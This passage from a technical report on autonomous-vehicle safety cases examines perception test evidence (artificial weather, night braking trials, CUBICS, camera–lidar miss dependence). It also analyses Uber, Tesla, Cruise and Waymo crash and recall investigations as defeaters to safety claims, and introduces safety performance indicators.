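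A company could therefore use artificial snow to choose between models, but artificial fog would be a poor guide. Even a high correlation does not show that a model's performance drops as much in real weather as in artificial weather. The fog result undermines the evidence in a safety case that presents tests on edited images as fog tests. If the safety case describes the tests accurately, the result instead weakens the inference from edited images to real fog.

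Artificial weather may be more useful for training. Gurbindo, Brando and colleagues (2025) added generated weather images to the training data and report more robust detection, both in a simulator and on real images (*Object detection in adverse weather conditions for autonomous vehicles using Instruct Pix2Pix*). *Weather Adaptive Autonomous Driving* (2026) investigates another possible repair, acting on less confident detections in bad weather, and the extra false alarms this causes. The shuttle would then have to recognise the weather correctly. The same paper notes that the real test sets are small, with only 101 images in one of them, Foggy Driving.

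### Production cars at night

Track tests avoid two of these weaknesses, because they use systems on sale and count collisions instead of missed objects. In *A case study of nighttime pedestrian automatic emergency braking performance*, Kidd and Spivey (2025) tested three cars for the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an American research group backed by insurers. Each car approached a dummy crossing the road at 40 km/h, the shuttle's top speed. The dummy wore black clothes, white clothes, black clothes with a reflective jacket, or black clothes with reflective strips at the joints. The street lighting was 0, 10 or 20 lux.

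The cars hit the dummy in 59 per cent of 167 trials. The Honda CR-V hit it in 84 per cent of its trials, the Mazda CX-5 in 88 per cent and the Subaru Forester in 2 per cent. Two of the three systems combined cameras with radar, so at least one of the two cars that did badly had radar.

The Honda performed worse when the dummy wore reflective clothing, which helps human drivers. It never slowed for the jacket or the strips, although it did slow for plain black clothes once there was some street lighting. The Mazda never slowed for the strips either. With the dummy in black, the Mazda slowed by an average of 84 per cent at 20 lux but only 31 per cent at 10 lux. If a city cut its lighting from 20 to 10 lux by switching off every second lamp, the Mazda's average speed on reaching the dummy would rise from about 6 to about 28 km/h.

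A pedestrian in reflective strips on a dark city street is clearly within C1. The trials would rebut a claim that the Honda's or the Mazda's system reliably stops for pedestrians at night. They supply an undercutting defeater for the shuttle: "Unless the recorded drives included nobody in reflective strips."

The Subaru avoided the dummy in 52 of 53 trials, which supports the opposite view, that a system can cope with all these variations. With so few trials, though, its failure rate over the same mix of conditions could still be as high as about 1 in 12, at 95 per cent confidence. That is far above the 1 in 10,000 in A1, but the Subaru's driver is also supposed to be watching the road.

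In an earlier IIHS night test, more than half of 23 cars either failed to detect the dummy or slowed too late, according to Fortune (2022). The later test's three cars are too few to show whether the typical car has improved since. Overall, pedestrian braking reduces crashes by 27 per cent, according to IIHS's *High-visibility clothing may thwart pedestrian crash prevention sensors* (2025), though Kidd and Spivey add that earlier research found no benefit on unlit roads at night.

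### CUBICS: estimating performance by situation

A single score for all conditions can hide a weakness in one of them. In *CUBICS*, Herd, Kelly and Trapp (2026) divide the ODD into situations and estimate a component's performance in each. The method needs a list of context dimensions, such as rain, wind and time of day, with the possible values of each and an estimate of how often each value occurs. It also needs a record of the component's successes and failures, which can come from tests or from "shadow mode", in which the component runs in a vehicle without controlling it.

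The calculation uses the belief, disbelief and uncertainty of Subjective Logic:

1. Engineers combine the values into situations. Rain or no rain, high or low wind, and day or night give eight.
2. They multiply the estimates for the separate values to get the probability of each situation.
3. They add each success or failure to the count for its situation. If the situation is unclear, they split the observation. A miss that took place in rain with 80 per cent probability adds 0.8 of a failure to the rainy count and 0.2 to the dry one.
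4. They turn each situation's counts into an opinion, and weight the opinions by the probabilities from step 2 to obtain an overall estimate.

Step 2 treats the dimensions as independent, which resembles the mistake in A2. If it rains 20 per cent of the time and the wind is high 20 per cent of the time, multiplying these figures implies that both happen together 4 per cent of the time. But if half the rain comes with high wind, they actually happen together 10 per cent of the time.

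Herd and colleagues first tested the method on 5,000 simulated observations with known failure rates. The estimates approached the true rates in all eight situations but remained more uncertain in the rare ones. They then applied the method to a YOLOv12 detector, using the 10,000 validation images of BDD100K.

| Situation | People found | People missed | Expected recall | Uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
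| All situations pooled | 16,101 | 8,549 | 65.3% | 0.0001 |
| Clear day | 2,758 | 1,484 | 65.0% | 0.0005 |
| Rainy night | 218 | 157 | 58.1% | 0.0053 |
| Foggy dawn or dusk | 5 | 17 | 25.0% | 0.0833 |

The table shows that the pooled recall does not support a claim about every situation. The detector lost about 7 percentage points on rainy nights, which C1 allows if the rain is light. That is much less than the 19 points YOLO11m lost at night in Mahin and colleagues' test. One likely reason is that YOLOv12 was trained on BDD100K, which includes rain and darkness. If so, a company may be able to limit such losses by collecting its training data in the conditions it intends to drive in.

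Recall in foggy dawn or dusk is 25 per cent, which is hardly adequate, although Herd and colleagues cite these conditions as a case where recall appears adequate but the data are thin. An ordinary 95 per cent confidence interval for 5 out of 22 runs from about 8 to 45 per cent, well below the pooled figure. The interval treats the 22 people as independent, but if they came from a handful of images, one distant group could account for many of the misses.

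The weighted overall estimate has the same expected recall as the pooled one, 65.3 per cent, but about 21 times the uncertainty. The shuttle company could replace the dataset's frequencies with its own. If half its encounters took place on clear days and half on rainy nights, the expected recall would be

0.5 × 65.0% + 0.5 × 58.1% = 61.6%.

The method is more fragile when observations are assigned to the wrong situation. Herd and colleagues deliberately moved clear-day cases into the adverse situations and concluded that such errors mainly blur the differences between situations. With only 22 foggy cases, the effect can be worse. If 1 per cent of the clear-day cases were mislabelled "foggy dawn or dusk", the expected recall for that situation would double to about 51 per cent. The uncertainty given by the method's formula would fall from 0.083 to 0.030, even though the estimate had become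 less accurate.

CUBICS also counts a missed pedestrian 5 metres away the same as one 80 metres away. Herd and colleagues acknowledge that the overall estimate covers only the situations on the list. Driving into a low sun after a shower would probably count as driving on a clear day.

### Objects absent from training

A detector learns a fixed set of classes, so the shuttle company also assumes that those classes cover whatever appears in the road. *What Demands Attention in Urban Street Scenes?* (2025), a survey of test sets, calls an object an anomaly if it is absent from the training data. In the usual test, software must mark the pixels of such objects.

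*Road-Aware Anomaly Segmentation with Query-Guided Polygons and CLIP in Autonomous Driving* (2026) presents a method that detects unfamiliar objects without needing examples of them. On one public test set, a setting that catches 95 per cent of the anomalous pixels wrongly marks only 2.89 per cent of the ordinary ones. This supports the assumption that a vehicle can detect objects it cannot identify. But in an image with a million ordinary pixels, that rate means about 29,000 wrongly marked pixels. Whether the shuttle would brake for them depends on how they cluster, which the percentage does not measure. The test objects are also conspicuous.

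Most early tests used only camera images, so *Spotting the Unexpected (STU)* (2025) introduced a set of real lidar recordings. According to *Neural Distribution Prior for LiDAR Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026), the set has 72 driving sequences, with anomalies from real traffic as well as buckets, chairs and surfboards that the STU team placed there. *Learning to Identify Out-of-Distribution Objects for 3D LiDAR Anomaly Segmentation* (2026) describes a cheaper approach, which inserts computer models of objects into existing lidar scans. The models include bookshelves and wardrobes, resized to stand in for debris.

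G1 concerns pedestrians, so the shuttle's failure to notice a bucket does not count against it. The important case for G1 is a person in an unfamiliar posture, such as someone lying in the road. The tests with inserted models include no people, because "person" is already one of the software's existing classes. Good scores for detecting wardrobes therefore neither confirm nor refute the defeater "Unless someone is lying in the road," which undercuts the inference from tests on standing pedestrians to G2.

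### Whether sensors miss the same objects

A2 is the assumption that camera and lidar errors are independent. In *Mining Cross-Modal Perception Gaps in Autonomous Driving*, Cao, Jaber and colleagues (2026) ran a camera-only and a lidar-only detector on the same scenes from nuScenes, a public driving dataset, and recorded which detectors found each of 187,544 labelled objects. The last column below is the share of objects that both would miss if their errors were independent, which is the product of their miss rates.

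| Objects | Camera missed | Lidar missed | Both missed | Both, if independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrians | 57.9% | 50.8% | 37.1% | 29.4% |
| All objects within 10 m | 18.7% | 15.6% | 5.2% | 2.9% |
| All objects at 10–30 m | 42.5% | 31.0% | 19.7% | 13.2% |
| All objects beyond 50 m | 77.1% | 62.1% | 58.3% | 47.9% |

For these two detectors, the results rebut the equivalent of A2. The lidar detector missed 64 per cent of the pedestrians that the camera detector missed, but only 33 per cent of those the camera detector found. Distance explains part of this, since both detectors perform worse on faraway objects, but the dependence remains within each distance band. It is proportionally largest close to the vehicle, where the joint miss rate is almost twice the product of their separate miss rates. This is a problem for a calculation like the shuttle's, because a shared cause can account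 for most joint misses when misses are rare, even though it adds little when each sensor misses half of all objects.

Two features of the experiment make the miss rates look worse than they are. Some of the labelled objects were partly hidden behind others, and a detection counted only if it located the object accurately. For a pedestrian in a box 70 cm square, a position error of about 40 cm was enough to count as a miss, although a shuttle might still have braked. Cao and colleagues did not compare weather or lighting conditions, so the experiment can't show how the two sensors fail together in spray or glare.

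The lidar detector still found 36 per cent of the pedestrians that the camera detector missed. *Methodology for an Analysis of Influencing Factors on 3D Object Detection Performance* (2024) suggests a reason. It compared three camera and three lidar detectors and found that the camera detectors depended more on a pedestrian's distance and apparent size, while the lidar detectors depended more on how fast the pedestrian was moving. Diverse sensors reduce misses, but by less than multiplying their individual miss rates implies.

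Researchers have disagreed for years about whether different types of sensors fail independently. *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (2017) argued that camera and lidar errors were likely to be approximately independent even in bad weather, because the camera would miss real objects while the lidar would report nonexistent ones. Berk et al. (2018) left the dependence between sensor types for future work. *Does Redundancy in AI Perception Systems Help to Test for Super-Human Automated Driving Performance?* (2021) found correlated errors among neural networks that read the same sensor's data, and warned against assuming that errors from different sensors are independent. Cao and colleagues have now measured the dependence for one camera and lidar pair.

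They leave radar to future work. *Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) argues, without measuring it, that sensor failures are reasonably independent under an isolated condition, such as direct sunlight that blinds a camera while the radar keeps working. This is a reason to consider radar for the shuttle, which has none. The paper adds that failures can stop being independent when software delays the sensor data before the vehicle combines it, or when the sensors' calibration drifts although each still appears healthy.

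### Detection scores and collision risk

Recall counts every labelled object equally. *Risk Ranked Recall* (2021) points out that a detector that finds two of four vehicles has a recall of 50 per cent whichever two it finds. The paper proposes separate recall figures for objects that pose an imminent risk of collision and for those that could become a risk. For the shuttle, a detector that misses 50 people in 1,000, all on distant pavements, is safer than one that misses 10 in 1,000, all within stopping distance.

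Such reversals also occur with real detectors. *A Comprehensive Safety Metric to Evaluate Perception in Autonomous Systems* (2025) scored three image detectors by how well they found collision-relevant objects. In a motorway scenario, the detector that found the fewest objects overall found the most collision-relevant ones. The scenarios were small, and the rural one contained only two objects, so the result shows that a reversal can happen but not how often.

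*On Offline Evaluation of 3D Object Detection for Autonomous Driving*, a larger study from 2023, supports the usual scores. It ran 16 detectors in a simulated self-driving car and compared their detection scores with how well the car drove. Mean average precision, the standard score, correlated highly with driving performance. A variant designed for driving predicted performance even better, while scores based on how errors affect the car's planned path were clearly worse predictors. The shuttle company could reasonably use an average score to choose between detectors.

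A correlation across 16 detectors gives no collision rate for any of them, so it could not show that the chosen detector is safe enough. The defeater "Unless the missed people are the ones in the shuttle's path" would undercut the step from recall to G1, even if every recorded drive lay inside the ODD. Some dangerous errors don't lower recall. In an example from Salay and colleagues, a detector reports an oncoming car but repeatedly misjudges its position, so the automated vehicle miscalculates the car's speed and turns left across the car's path.

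## Crash and recall investigations

Crash reports and recall filings show which conditions have led to failures on public roads. In the United States, the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigates the causes of selected crashes and makes recommendations, but it can't order a repair. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) regulates vehicle safety. When it suspects a defect, it opens a preliminary evaluation. It may then upgrade the evaluation to an engineering analysis and request a recall. A manufacturer that recalls vehicles files a short report on the defect, the events behind the decision and the remedy, which for a driverless fleet is usually a software update. Because the manufacturer writes the report, its account of the cause deserves some caution.

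The companies' full safety cases were mostly not public, so the claims and defeaters below are reconstructions. The documents establish what each vehicle did, and each claim is one that a safety argument for that vehicle would have needed.

### Uber in Tempe, 2018

At 9:58 p.m. on 18 March 2018, an Uber test car killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona, away from any crossing. The car, a modified Volvo, was driving itself with an operator in the driver's seat. The trip was within Uber's limits, which allowed night driving, wet or dry urban roads and speeds up to 45 mph (72 km/h). NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) records, second by second, how the software classified her.

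| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Other | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the lane to the car's left |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Vehicle and other, alternating | Stationary and along the left lane, alternating |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the left lane |
| 1.5 | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
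| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane and fully in its path |

The sensors detected the pedestrian in good time, but the software never classified her as one. Each time the classification changed, the software discarded her earlier positions. With only one position, it could not calculate her speed or direction, so it predicted that she would stay where she was. When a classification lasted for another reading, the software assumed she had the usual goal of that type of object, which for vehicles and bicycles is usually to travel along their lane. Neither prediction could describe somebody walking across the road.

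Uber had limited automatic braking to 7 metres per second squared and made it build up gradually. Within those limits, the car needed about 42 metres to stop. At the speed it was travelling, it covered that distance in 2.1 seconds, but the software recognised the emergency only 1.2 seconds before impact. The software then suppressed braking for one second, because Uber wanted to avoid needless emergency stops. After that second, hard braking could no longer prevent the collision, so the software sounded an alarm and planned a gentle slowdown. The car hit the pedestrian at 39 mph (63 km/h).

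Even a correct classification might not have been enough, because the software gave pedestrians no expected goal away from crossings and couldn't predict that they would cross unless it tracked and classified them consistently. Uber knew that people crossed the road away from crossings, and trained its operators to watch for them by using motorised dummies on a closed course. The operators told investigators that they met such people on the road, "routinely" according to one passage of the NTSB's report and "occasionally" according to another.

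The NTSB gave the operator's inattention as the probable cause and listed Uber's inadequate risk assessment among the contributing factors. The operator's phone was streaming a television show, and she was looking down for 34 per cent of the time the car was moving. An attentive operator would have had 2 to 4 seconds to react. Uber had switched off the Volvo's own emergency braking because its radar and Uber's could interfere with each other. In Volvo's simulations, that system avoided the collision in 17 of 20 variations of the pedestrian's movement and cut the impact speed to below 10 mph in the other three.

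After the crash, Uber changed the software to keep an object's history when its classification changed, to expect people to cross anywhere, and to brake without the one-second delay. It also reactivated Volvo's braking system and resumed testing on a one-mile loop at up to 25 mph. In Uber's simulation of the same crash, the new software identified the woman 4.5 seconds before the original impact and stopped the car in time. The simulation shows that Uber repaired the known fault, but it is weak evidence that the car would avoid other pedestrians.

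The crash defeats the claim that the car predicts the path of anyone entering the road, because the claim fails when someone crosses outside a marked crossing while the car keeps changing its classification of them.

The invented shuttle's argument has a similar weakness. S1 divides the risk into detecting pedestrians and stopping for them, and leaves out predicting where they will go. The Uber car's sensors had registered the woman while there was still room to stop. A track test with a dummy that the software always classifies correctly would support G3, the claim about stopping, without exposing this fault.

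### Tesla and limits that software does not enforce

In May 2016, a Tesla Model S on Autopilot hit a lorry that was turning across a highway near Williston, Florida, killing the Tesla's driver. Autopilot steers and controls speed under a driver's supervision. Tesla had designed it for highways without crossing traffic and said so in the owner's manual, but the software let drivers use it elsewhere. The US National Transportation Safety Board included the driver's inattention and overreliance on automation in the probable cause, and recommended that manufacturers restrict such systems to the conditions they were designed for.

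Tesla argued that ODD limits don't apply to driver assistance, because the supervising driver decides where to use it. That makes the driver's judgement an assumption of the safety argument, even if it is a reasonable account of legal responsibility. In March 2019, another Tesla on Autopilot hit a crossing lorry in Delray Beach, Florida, killing the Tesla's driver. This time NTSB named Tesla's failure to limit the system's use as a contributing factor. In December 2023, Tesla recalled about two million cars to add checks and warnings, including some for use away from controlled-access highways.

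The claim "Drivers use Autopilot only on the roads it was designed for" has the defeater "Unless the software lets them switch it on elsewhere."

An incomplete ODD and an unenforced one require different fixes to the safety argument. If the ODD doesn't mention crossing traffic, the company has to decide whether it meant to include roads with side turnings and, if it did, collect evidence for them. If the ODD clearly excludes such roads, a driver who uses the system on one has left the ODD, as the shuttle did in the cloudburst, and more tests on motorways would not help. The company then needs either software that restricts where the system can be used or evidence that drivers obey the manual.

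Uber used both methods in one vehicle. Its software could start only on a route the company had mapped in advance, which enforced the geographical part of the ODD. Operators had to enforce the weather limits. The map restriction worked on the night of the crash, but it did not keep the car off the road because the car was inside its ODD.

Enforcing a limit on visibility is harder, because the vehicle has to detect that its view is poor. After four crashes in conditions such as sun glare, fog and airborne dust, NHTSA opened an inquiry in October 2024 into whether Tesla's more capable system, Full Self-Driving, could detect reduced visibility and respond appropriately. In March 2026 the agency upgraded the inquiry to an engineering analysis, which could lead it to seek a recall, as Transport Topics reported. By then it had recorded nine crashes, one of them fatal.

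The engineering analysis covers an estimated 3,203,754 vehicles. NHTSA (2026) suspects that the software fails to detect a degraded state and warn the driver, but has not yet confirmed this. If it does, the claim "The driver takes over when the cameras can no longer see well enough" has the defeater "Unless the software fails to detect that their view has deteriorated."

### Cruise in San Francisco, 2023

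On 2 October 2023, a human-driven car in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless car operated by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The Cruise car hit her and stopped. It then tried to pull over and dragged her about 6 metres. She survived with serious injuries.

Cruise commissioned two reviews. Koopman (2024), who analysed both, describes a 109-page report by the law firm Quinn Emanuel, largely about who told whom what, and a redacted 86-page technical analysis by the engineering firm Exponent. According to Carrier Management (2024), Exponent found that the car failed to detect the woman's location, misjudged which part of the car had hit her, and was wrong about its own position. These errors led it to drive on instead of making an emergency stop.

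According to Cruise's recall report, after a collision the car either pulled over or stayed where it was, depending on who else was involved, where the impact was and how severe it seemed. Cruise states that its collision detection software could make the car pull over when that was the wrong response, for instance after hitting a pedestrian "positioned low on the ground in the path of the AV". The remedy was a software update to keep the car stationary after a similar collision.

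Pulling out of traffic is sensible after a collision that only scrapes a door. Cruise's rules also included stopping and staying still, but the car didn't use that response because it misclassified the collision. The claim is "After a collision, the car stays still if moving could injure someone", and its defeater is "Unless the person is on the ground and the software misjudges the impact."

This crash also exposes a gap in G1, which covers only the risk of hitting a pedestrian. The shuttle could satisfy G1 and still regularly make injuries worse by moving after it hits someone. The company would need a separate claim about what the shuttle does after an impact, supported by tests in which the dummy ends up under the shuttle.

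California's Department of Motor Vehicles suspended Cruise's driverless permits three weeks after the crash. According to Cruise, one of the department's reasons was that the company hadn't disclosed the dragging at a meeting the morning after it happened. The dispute was more about candour than software, but regulators rely on companies' recordings to reconstruct crashes, and a misleading first account could have led them to look for the wrong defeater.

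### Waymo's recalls of 2024 and 2025

Waymo, which runs a large driverless taxi fleet, filed the first of a series of recalls in February 2024, after two collisions in Phoenix the previous December. A tow truck was pulling a pickup that faced backwards and stuck out at an angle. One Waymo car hit the pickup, and another hit it a few minutes later. The software had detected the pickup but predicted its movement incorrectly, because the tow truck and the pickup pointed in different directions. Waymo updated the prediction software.

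The claim "The car predicts how nearby vehicles will move" therefore had the defeater "Unless a vehicle is under tow and points away from its direction of travel." Two human drivers might have made different mistakes, but these cars ran the same software, so an assumption that is false for one car is false for every car in the fleet that encounters the same condition.

In May 2024, also in Phoenix, an empty Waymo car hit a wooden utility pole while pulling over in an alley. The software had scored the pole too low for potential damage, and the map didn't mark a hard edge between the alley and the pole. Waymo corrected both the scoring and the map. The defeater for "The car stays clear of fixed objects" is "Unless the map omits the road edge and the software underrates the damage an object could cause."

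That month NHTSA opened an inquiry into Waymo's driving, based on 22 reports that included 17 collisions, according to CBT News' *NHTSA initiates investigation into Waymo self-driving vehicles*. Several of the collisions involved gates and chains. In May 2025 Waymo recalled the software version responsible, which it had already replaced across the fleet. The claim "The car detects obstacles across its lane" had the defeater "Unless the obstacle is as thin as a chain." An ODD that just lists "gates" wouldn't alert a reviewer to this defeater, just as "doors" in York's example leaves out the material, which affects lidar detection.

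In October 2025 NHTSA opened an inquiry after a Waymo car drove around a stopped school bus in Atlanta while children were getting off. Waymo then issued a recall, and its *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) states that cars that had stopped or were stopping for a school bus could drive on while its red lights were still flashing. The cars had therefore evidently recognised that they should stop. The filing also refers to features that keep Waymo's cars from obstructing priority vehicles, which suggests that two rules conflicted.

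For the claim "The car stays stopped for a school bus", a plausible defeater is "Unless another driving rule lets the car move while the lights are still flashing." Waymo finished installing its recall remedy in November 2025, but NTSB is investigating further incidents with school buses in Austin, Texas, from 12 and 14 January 2026. In November 2026 NHTSA opened a query into whether the recall had worked, because most of the reported incidents had happened after the remedy date, according to Engadget's *NHTSA investigates if Waymo robotaxis are still running school bus stop signs*.

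The school bus defeater should have stayed open even after the remedy was installed, until driving with the new software showed that the fault was gone.

### Floods, closed lanes and hand signals in 2026

On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo car in San Antonio, Texas, came to flood water on a road with a 40 mph limit. It detected that the water might be too deep to cross, slowed down and drove in anyway. That day, Waymo narrowed the "approved scope of operation", which amounts to the ODD, to exclude times and places with a higher risk of flooding on faster roads. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) covers 3,791 vehicles and attributes no fault to the detector. NHTSA noted in its acknowledgement letter that the final remedy was still under development.

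The defeater for the claim "The car is safe in the weather its operators allow" is "Unless a fast road is flooded." The interim repair uses weather controls and map changes, so it relies on forecasts and on maps of which roads flood, and the car doesn't have to recognise the boundary of its operating environment by itself. A blocked drain in light rain could flood a street that neither the forecasts nor the maps identify.

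On six occasions in April 2026, Waymo cars in Phoenix drove past signs closing a ramp and entered planned construction zones. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had improved its handling of closures. On 18 May, seven of its cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into lanes under construction. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) attributes these incidents to software that sometimes failed to recognise the construction zone and sometimes gave priority to avoiding other freeway hazards. In June, Waymo updated how the software recognises construction zones and sets its priorities and the car's speed. It also added operational measures for planned closures, and resumed freeway driving on 25 June.

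Waymo counted eight more closed-lane incidents between 1 October and 6 November, and three more on 9 November, according to *Waymo Recalls Its ENTIRE Robotaxi Fleet*, an account of the recall filing on the motoring site AutoSpies. California then barred the cars from its freeways as an "imminent hazard to public safety". The state cited three cars that had entered construction zones in Burlingame and one that had tried to pass a highway patrol car holding back traffic, according to Engadget's *Waymo recalls robotaxis after they drove into closed freeway lanes*. Waymo suspended freeway driving nationwide and filed another recall on 19 November, before it had finished a remedy. It reported no collisions or injuries from these events.

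The claim "The car stays out of closed lanes" has a defeater from the spring events, "Unless it misses the closure or ranks another hazard above it." The autumn incidents may have had a different cause, since Waymo attributes them to unusual circumstances.

A recall filed on the same day concerns police officers directing traffic. The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control* reports a collision after a Waymo car followed an officer's directions and its view of the officer was then temporarily blocked. AutoSpies adds that the car had stopped as directed on 8 May and moved off when it could no longer see the officer. Waymo completed a software update on 6 November. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports that each recall covers 4,488 vehicles, the whole driverless fleet.

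The defeater for the claim "The car obeys an officer's signal to stop" is "Unless another vehicle hides the officer." Similarly, a change in classification caused the Uber software to lose information it still needed. Engineers could test for both faults by hiding or relabelling a person for a second in a recorded drive and checking whether the planned path changes.

A power cut in San Francisco in December 2025 exposed an assumption about the remote staff who support Waymo's cars. The cars treated dark traffic lights as four-way stops but sometimes requested confirmation from them. So many requests arrived at once that some cars waited in the road and added to the congestion. The assumption "Remote staff answer promptly" holds for one broken light, but its defeater is "Unless a power cut makes many cars send requests at the same time." A single cause produced all the requests, just as spray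 can blind two sensors at once.

Two federal inquiries concern a crash on 23 January 2026, when a Waymo car hit a child near a school in Santa Monica, California. The child had run out from behind a double-parked car and reported minor injuries. NTSB has not yet determined the cause. The crash resembles the shuttle's journey past the school, where even a perfect detector might see a child too late. Until investigators establish what the Waymo car detected and when, it will be unclear whether its speed, its perception or neither was at fault.

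### Comparing the cases

The table covers eleven cases with a reported or suspected cause and leaves out the child in Santa Monica, the closed lanes in autumn and the power cut. "Description of the environment" includes expectations about how other road users behave.

| Case | Description of the environment | Perception |
|---|---|---|
| Uber, Tempe | No expectation of people crossing away from crossings | Unstable classification and lost history |
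| Tesla, unsuitable roads | Limit clear but not enforced | Not designed for crossing traffic |
| Tesla, poor visibility | No gap evident | Possible failure to detect a degraded view |
| Cruise, San Francisco | No gap evident | Wrong account of the collision |
| Waymo, towed pickup | Wrong expectation of its movement | No fault evident |
| Waymo, utility pole | Road edge missing from the map | Damage score too low |
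| Waymo, gates and chains | No gap evident | Obstacles missed or misjudged |
| Waymo, school buses | Condition known, response wrong | No fault evident |
| Waymo, flood | Flooded fast roads inside the approved scope | No fault, since the car detected the water |
| Waymo, construction zones in spring | Planned closures not kept off the cars' routes | Signs and zones missed |
| Waymo, hand signals | No gap evident | Officer's signal lost when hidden |

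On this reading, two of the eleven cases involved only a gap in the description of the environment, four involved only a perception fault, and three involved both. The other two involved an unenforced limit and a wrong response to a known condition. Some of these classifications are close calls. Cruise's engineers may never have considered that another vehicle could throw a person under the car, and Waymo's may have assumed that officers stay visible. If those two cases also counted as gaps, five cases would combine a gap with a perception fault.

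The flood and the Cruise crash called for different repairs. Better detection would not have kept the Waymo car out of the water, because the car detected the hazard and then responded badly. The Cruise car misjudged the situation even though it had a suitable response available, so a more complete ODD would not have kept it still. A company that treats every failure as a perception problem will collect more training images and leave its operating limits unchanged.

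Most of the eleven cases involve prediction, maps, priorities or memory. None is the simplest kind of missing condition, in which a detector overlooks an ordinary pedestrian in untested weather, although the suspected Tesla fault comes closest. The seven assumptions behind a perception argument cover some of these problems, especially the assumption that later stages tolerate the detector's errors. But a reviewer who checked only weather and detection rates would have missed the school buses, the towed pickup and the flood.

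Waymo runs a large fleet, owns the vehicles and files recalls even when nobody was hurt, so its large share of the table doesn't show that its cars are the most dangerous. A smaller company might not yet have encountered the conditions that led to these recalls, or might have encountered them without noticing.

### Rates and failures that caused no harm

Case reports seldom give the number of uneventful trips, but the NTSB noted that Uber's cars had driven the Tempe route about 50,000 times. If none of those trips had ended in a fatal crash, the company could have said with 95 per cent confidence that the risk of one was below about 1 in 17,000 trips. This figure would have applied to the car with an operator who could intervene, and wouldn't have shown how the software alone handled people crossing the road.

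Uber's earlier crash record showed no sign of the risk to pedestrians either. It listed 37 crashes and incidents in autonomous mode over the previous 18 months, and in none of them had the test car hit a pedestrian. Another vehicle had hit the test car in 33 cases, the test car had hit an object in two, and a pedestrian had vandalised it in two. The operators' accounts of people crossing the road outside marked crossings would have been a better guide to the risk.

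Recall filings sometimes include failures that caused no harm. Waymo's construction recall describes thirteen cars that entered closed areas in April and May, and mentions no injuries. The filing doesn't support a failure rate, because it gives neither the freeway miles driven nor the number of closures the cars passed correctly.

In the school bus inquiry, NHTSA used the distance Waymo's cars had driven to judge whether one incident was likely to be isolated. The cars had passed 100 million miles in July 2025 and were adding about two million a week, so the agency considered earlier similar incidents highly likely. To calculate a rate, it would also need to know how many stopped buses the cars had met.

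Fleet crash rates relate crashes to miles driven, which case reports don't. The most detailed published comparison with human drivers, by Kristofer Kusano and colleagues at Waymo, covers 56.7 million driverless miles up to January 2025. Waymo's cars had 92 per cent fewer crashes that injured pedestrians and 85 per cent fewer crashes with serious injuries than human drivers in the same areas. Waymo's employees wrote the study, but the crash reports behind it are public. Such large differences are strong evidence that the cars prevented many of the ordinary crashes that people cause.

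Deaths are too rare to support such firm conclusions. According to NTSB testimony to the US Senate, 36,560 people died on US roads in 2018, or about 1.1 for every 100 million miles driven. A fleet would need to drive about 265 million miles without a death to show, at 95 per cent confidence, that its rate was lower. Waymo had accumulated less than half that distance by July 2025. It also keeps changing its software and operating areas, so the miles don't all come from the same system.

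In April 2023, Cruise announced that its cars had had 54 per cent fewer collisions over their first million driverless miles than human drivers in a comparable setting. Even if that figure was accurate, it counted collisions and didn't measure what a car would do with a person underneath it. The company's permits were suspended six months later.

The Waymo comparison covers surface streets and ends before Waymo opened freeway rides to the public in November 2025. A safety argument that cites it to defend the cars' freeway driving faces the defeater "Unless closed freeway lanes cause failures that city streets do not."

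## Monitoring vehicles in service

Crash investigators usually learn of a false assumption after a vehicle has behaved unsafely. A company that keeps measuring its vehicles on the road can sometimes find one sooner, but it must decide in advance what to measure and which results would contradict each claim in its safety case.

### Safety performance indicators

UL 4600 calls such a measurement a safety performance indicator (SPI). *A More Precise Definition for ANSI/UL 4600 Safety Performance Indicators (SPIs)* (2021) describes an SPI as a metric with a threshold, attached to a claim. A camera's miss rate of 1 per cent is only a metric until someone states how low the rate must be for the claim to hold. Smooth cornering is an ordinary performance indicator unless a safety claim depends on it. If an SPI crosses its threshold, the claim is false and the company has to revise the argument.

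Lagging SPIs count harm or failures that have already occurred, such as collisions. Leading SPIs give earlier warning. Examples are the number of pedestrians that one sensor fails to detect and the number of detections with low confidence. The invented shuttle could have these two leading SPIs:

| | SPI for C1 | SPI for A1 |
|---|---|---|
| Claim | The shuttle carries passengers only in the conditions listed in C1. | The detector misses at most 1 in 10,000 pedestrian encounters within stopping distance. |
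| Metric | Minutes driven per month while roadside gauges record more than light rain | Misses among 10,000 randomly chosen encounters per month, which staff check by hand |
| Violation | More than 5 minutes | More than 3 misses |

C1 is a list and can't be false, so its SPI applies to the claim that the list implies. The threshold for A1 allows for chance variation. A detector with a true miss rate of 1 in 10,000 would have four or more misses in only about 2 per cent of months.

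Suppose again that 1 per cent of encounters take place in low sun on wet roads, where the detector misses 1 pedestrian in 100. Its overall miss rate is then about 2 in 10,000, and the SPI for A1 detects the problem in only about 14 per cent of months, which leaves a 40 per cent chance that it goes unnoticed for half a year. If staff counted low sun on wet roads separately, they would check about 100 such encounters a month and have a 63 per cent chance each month of finding at least one miss. But they would first have to think of the condition. The SPI for C1 would never reveal the problem, because C1 includes nothing about the sun.

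Data from a single vehicle is often not enough to show whether an SPI has crossed its threshold, so the company has to look at the history of the whole fleet. If its safety case allows one incident of some kind per 100 million kilometres, and an incident occurs after the fleet has driven 10 million, the company may have been unlucky, because even at the allowed rate there was about a 10 per cent chance of at least one incident by then.

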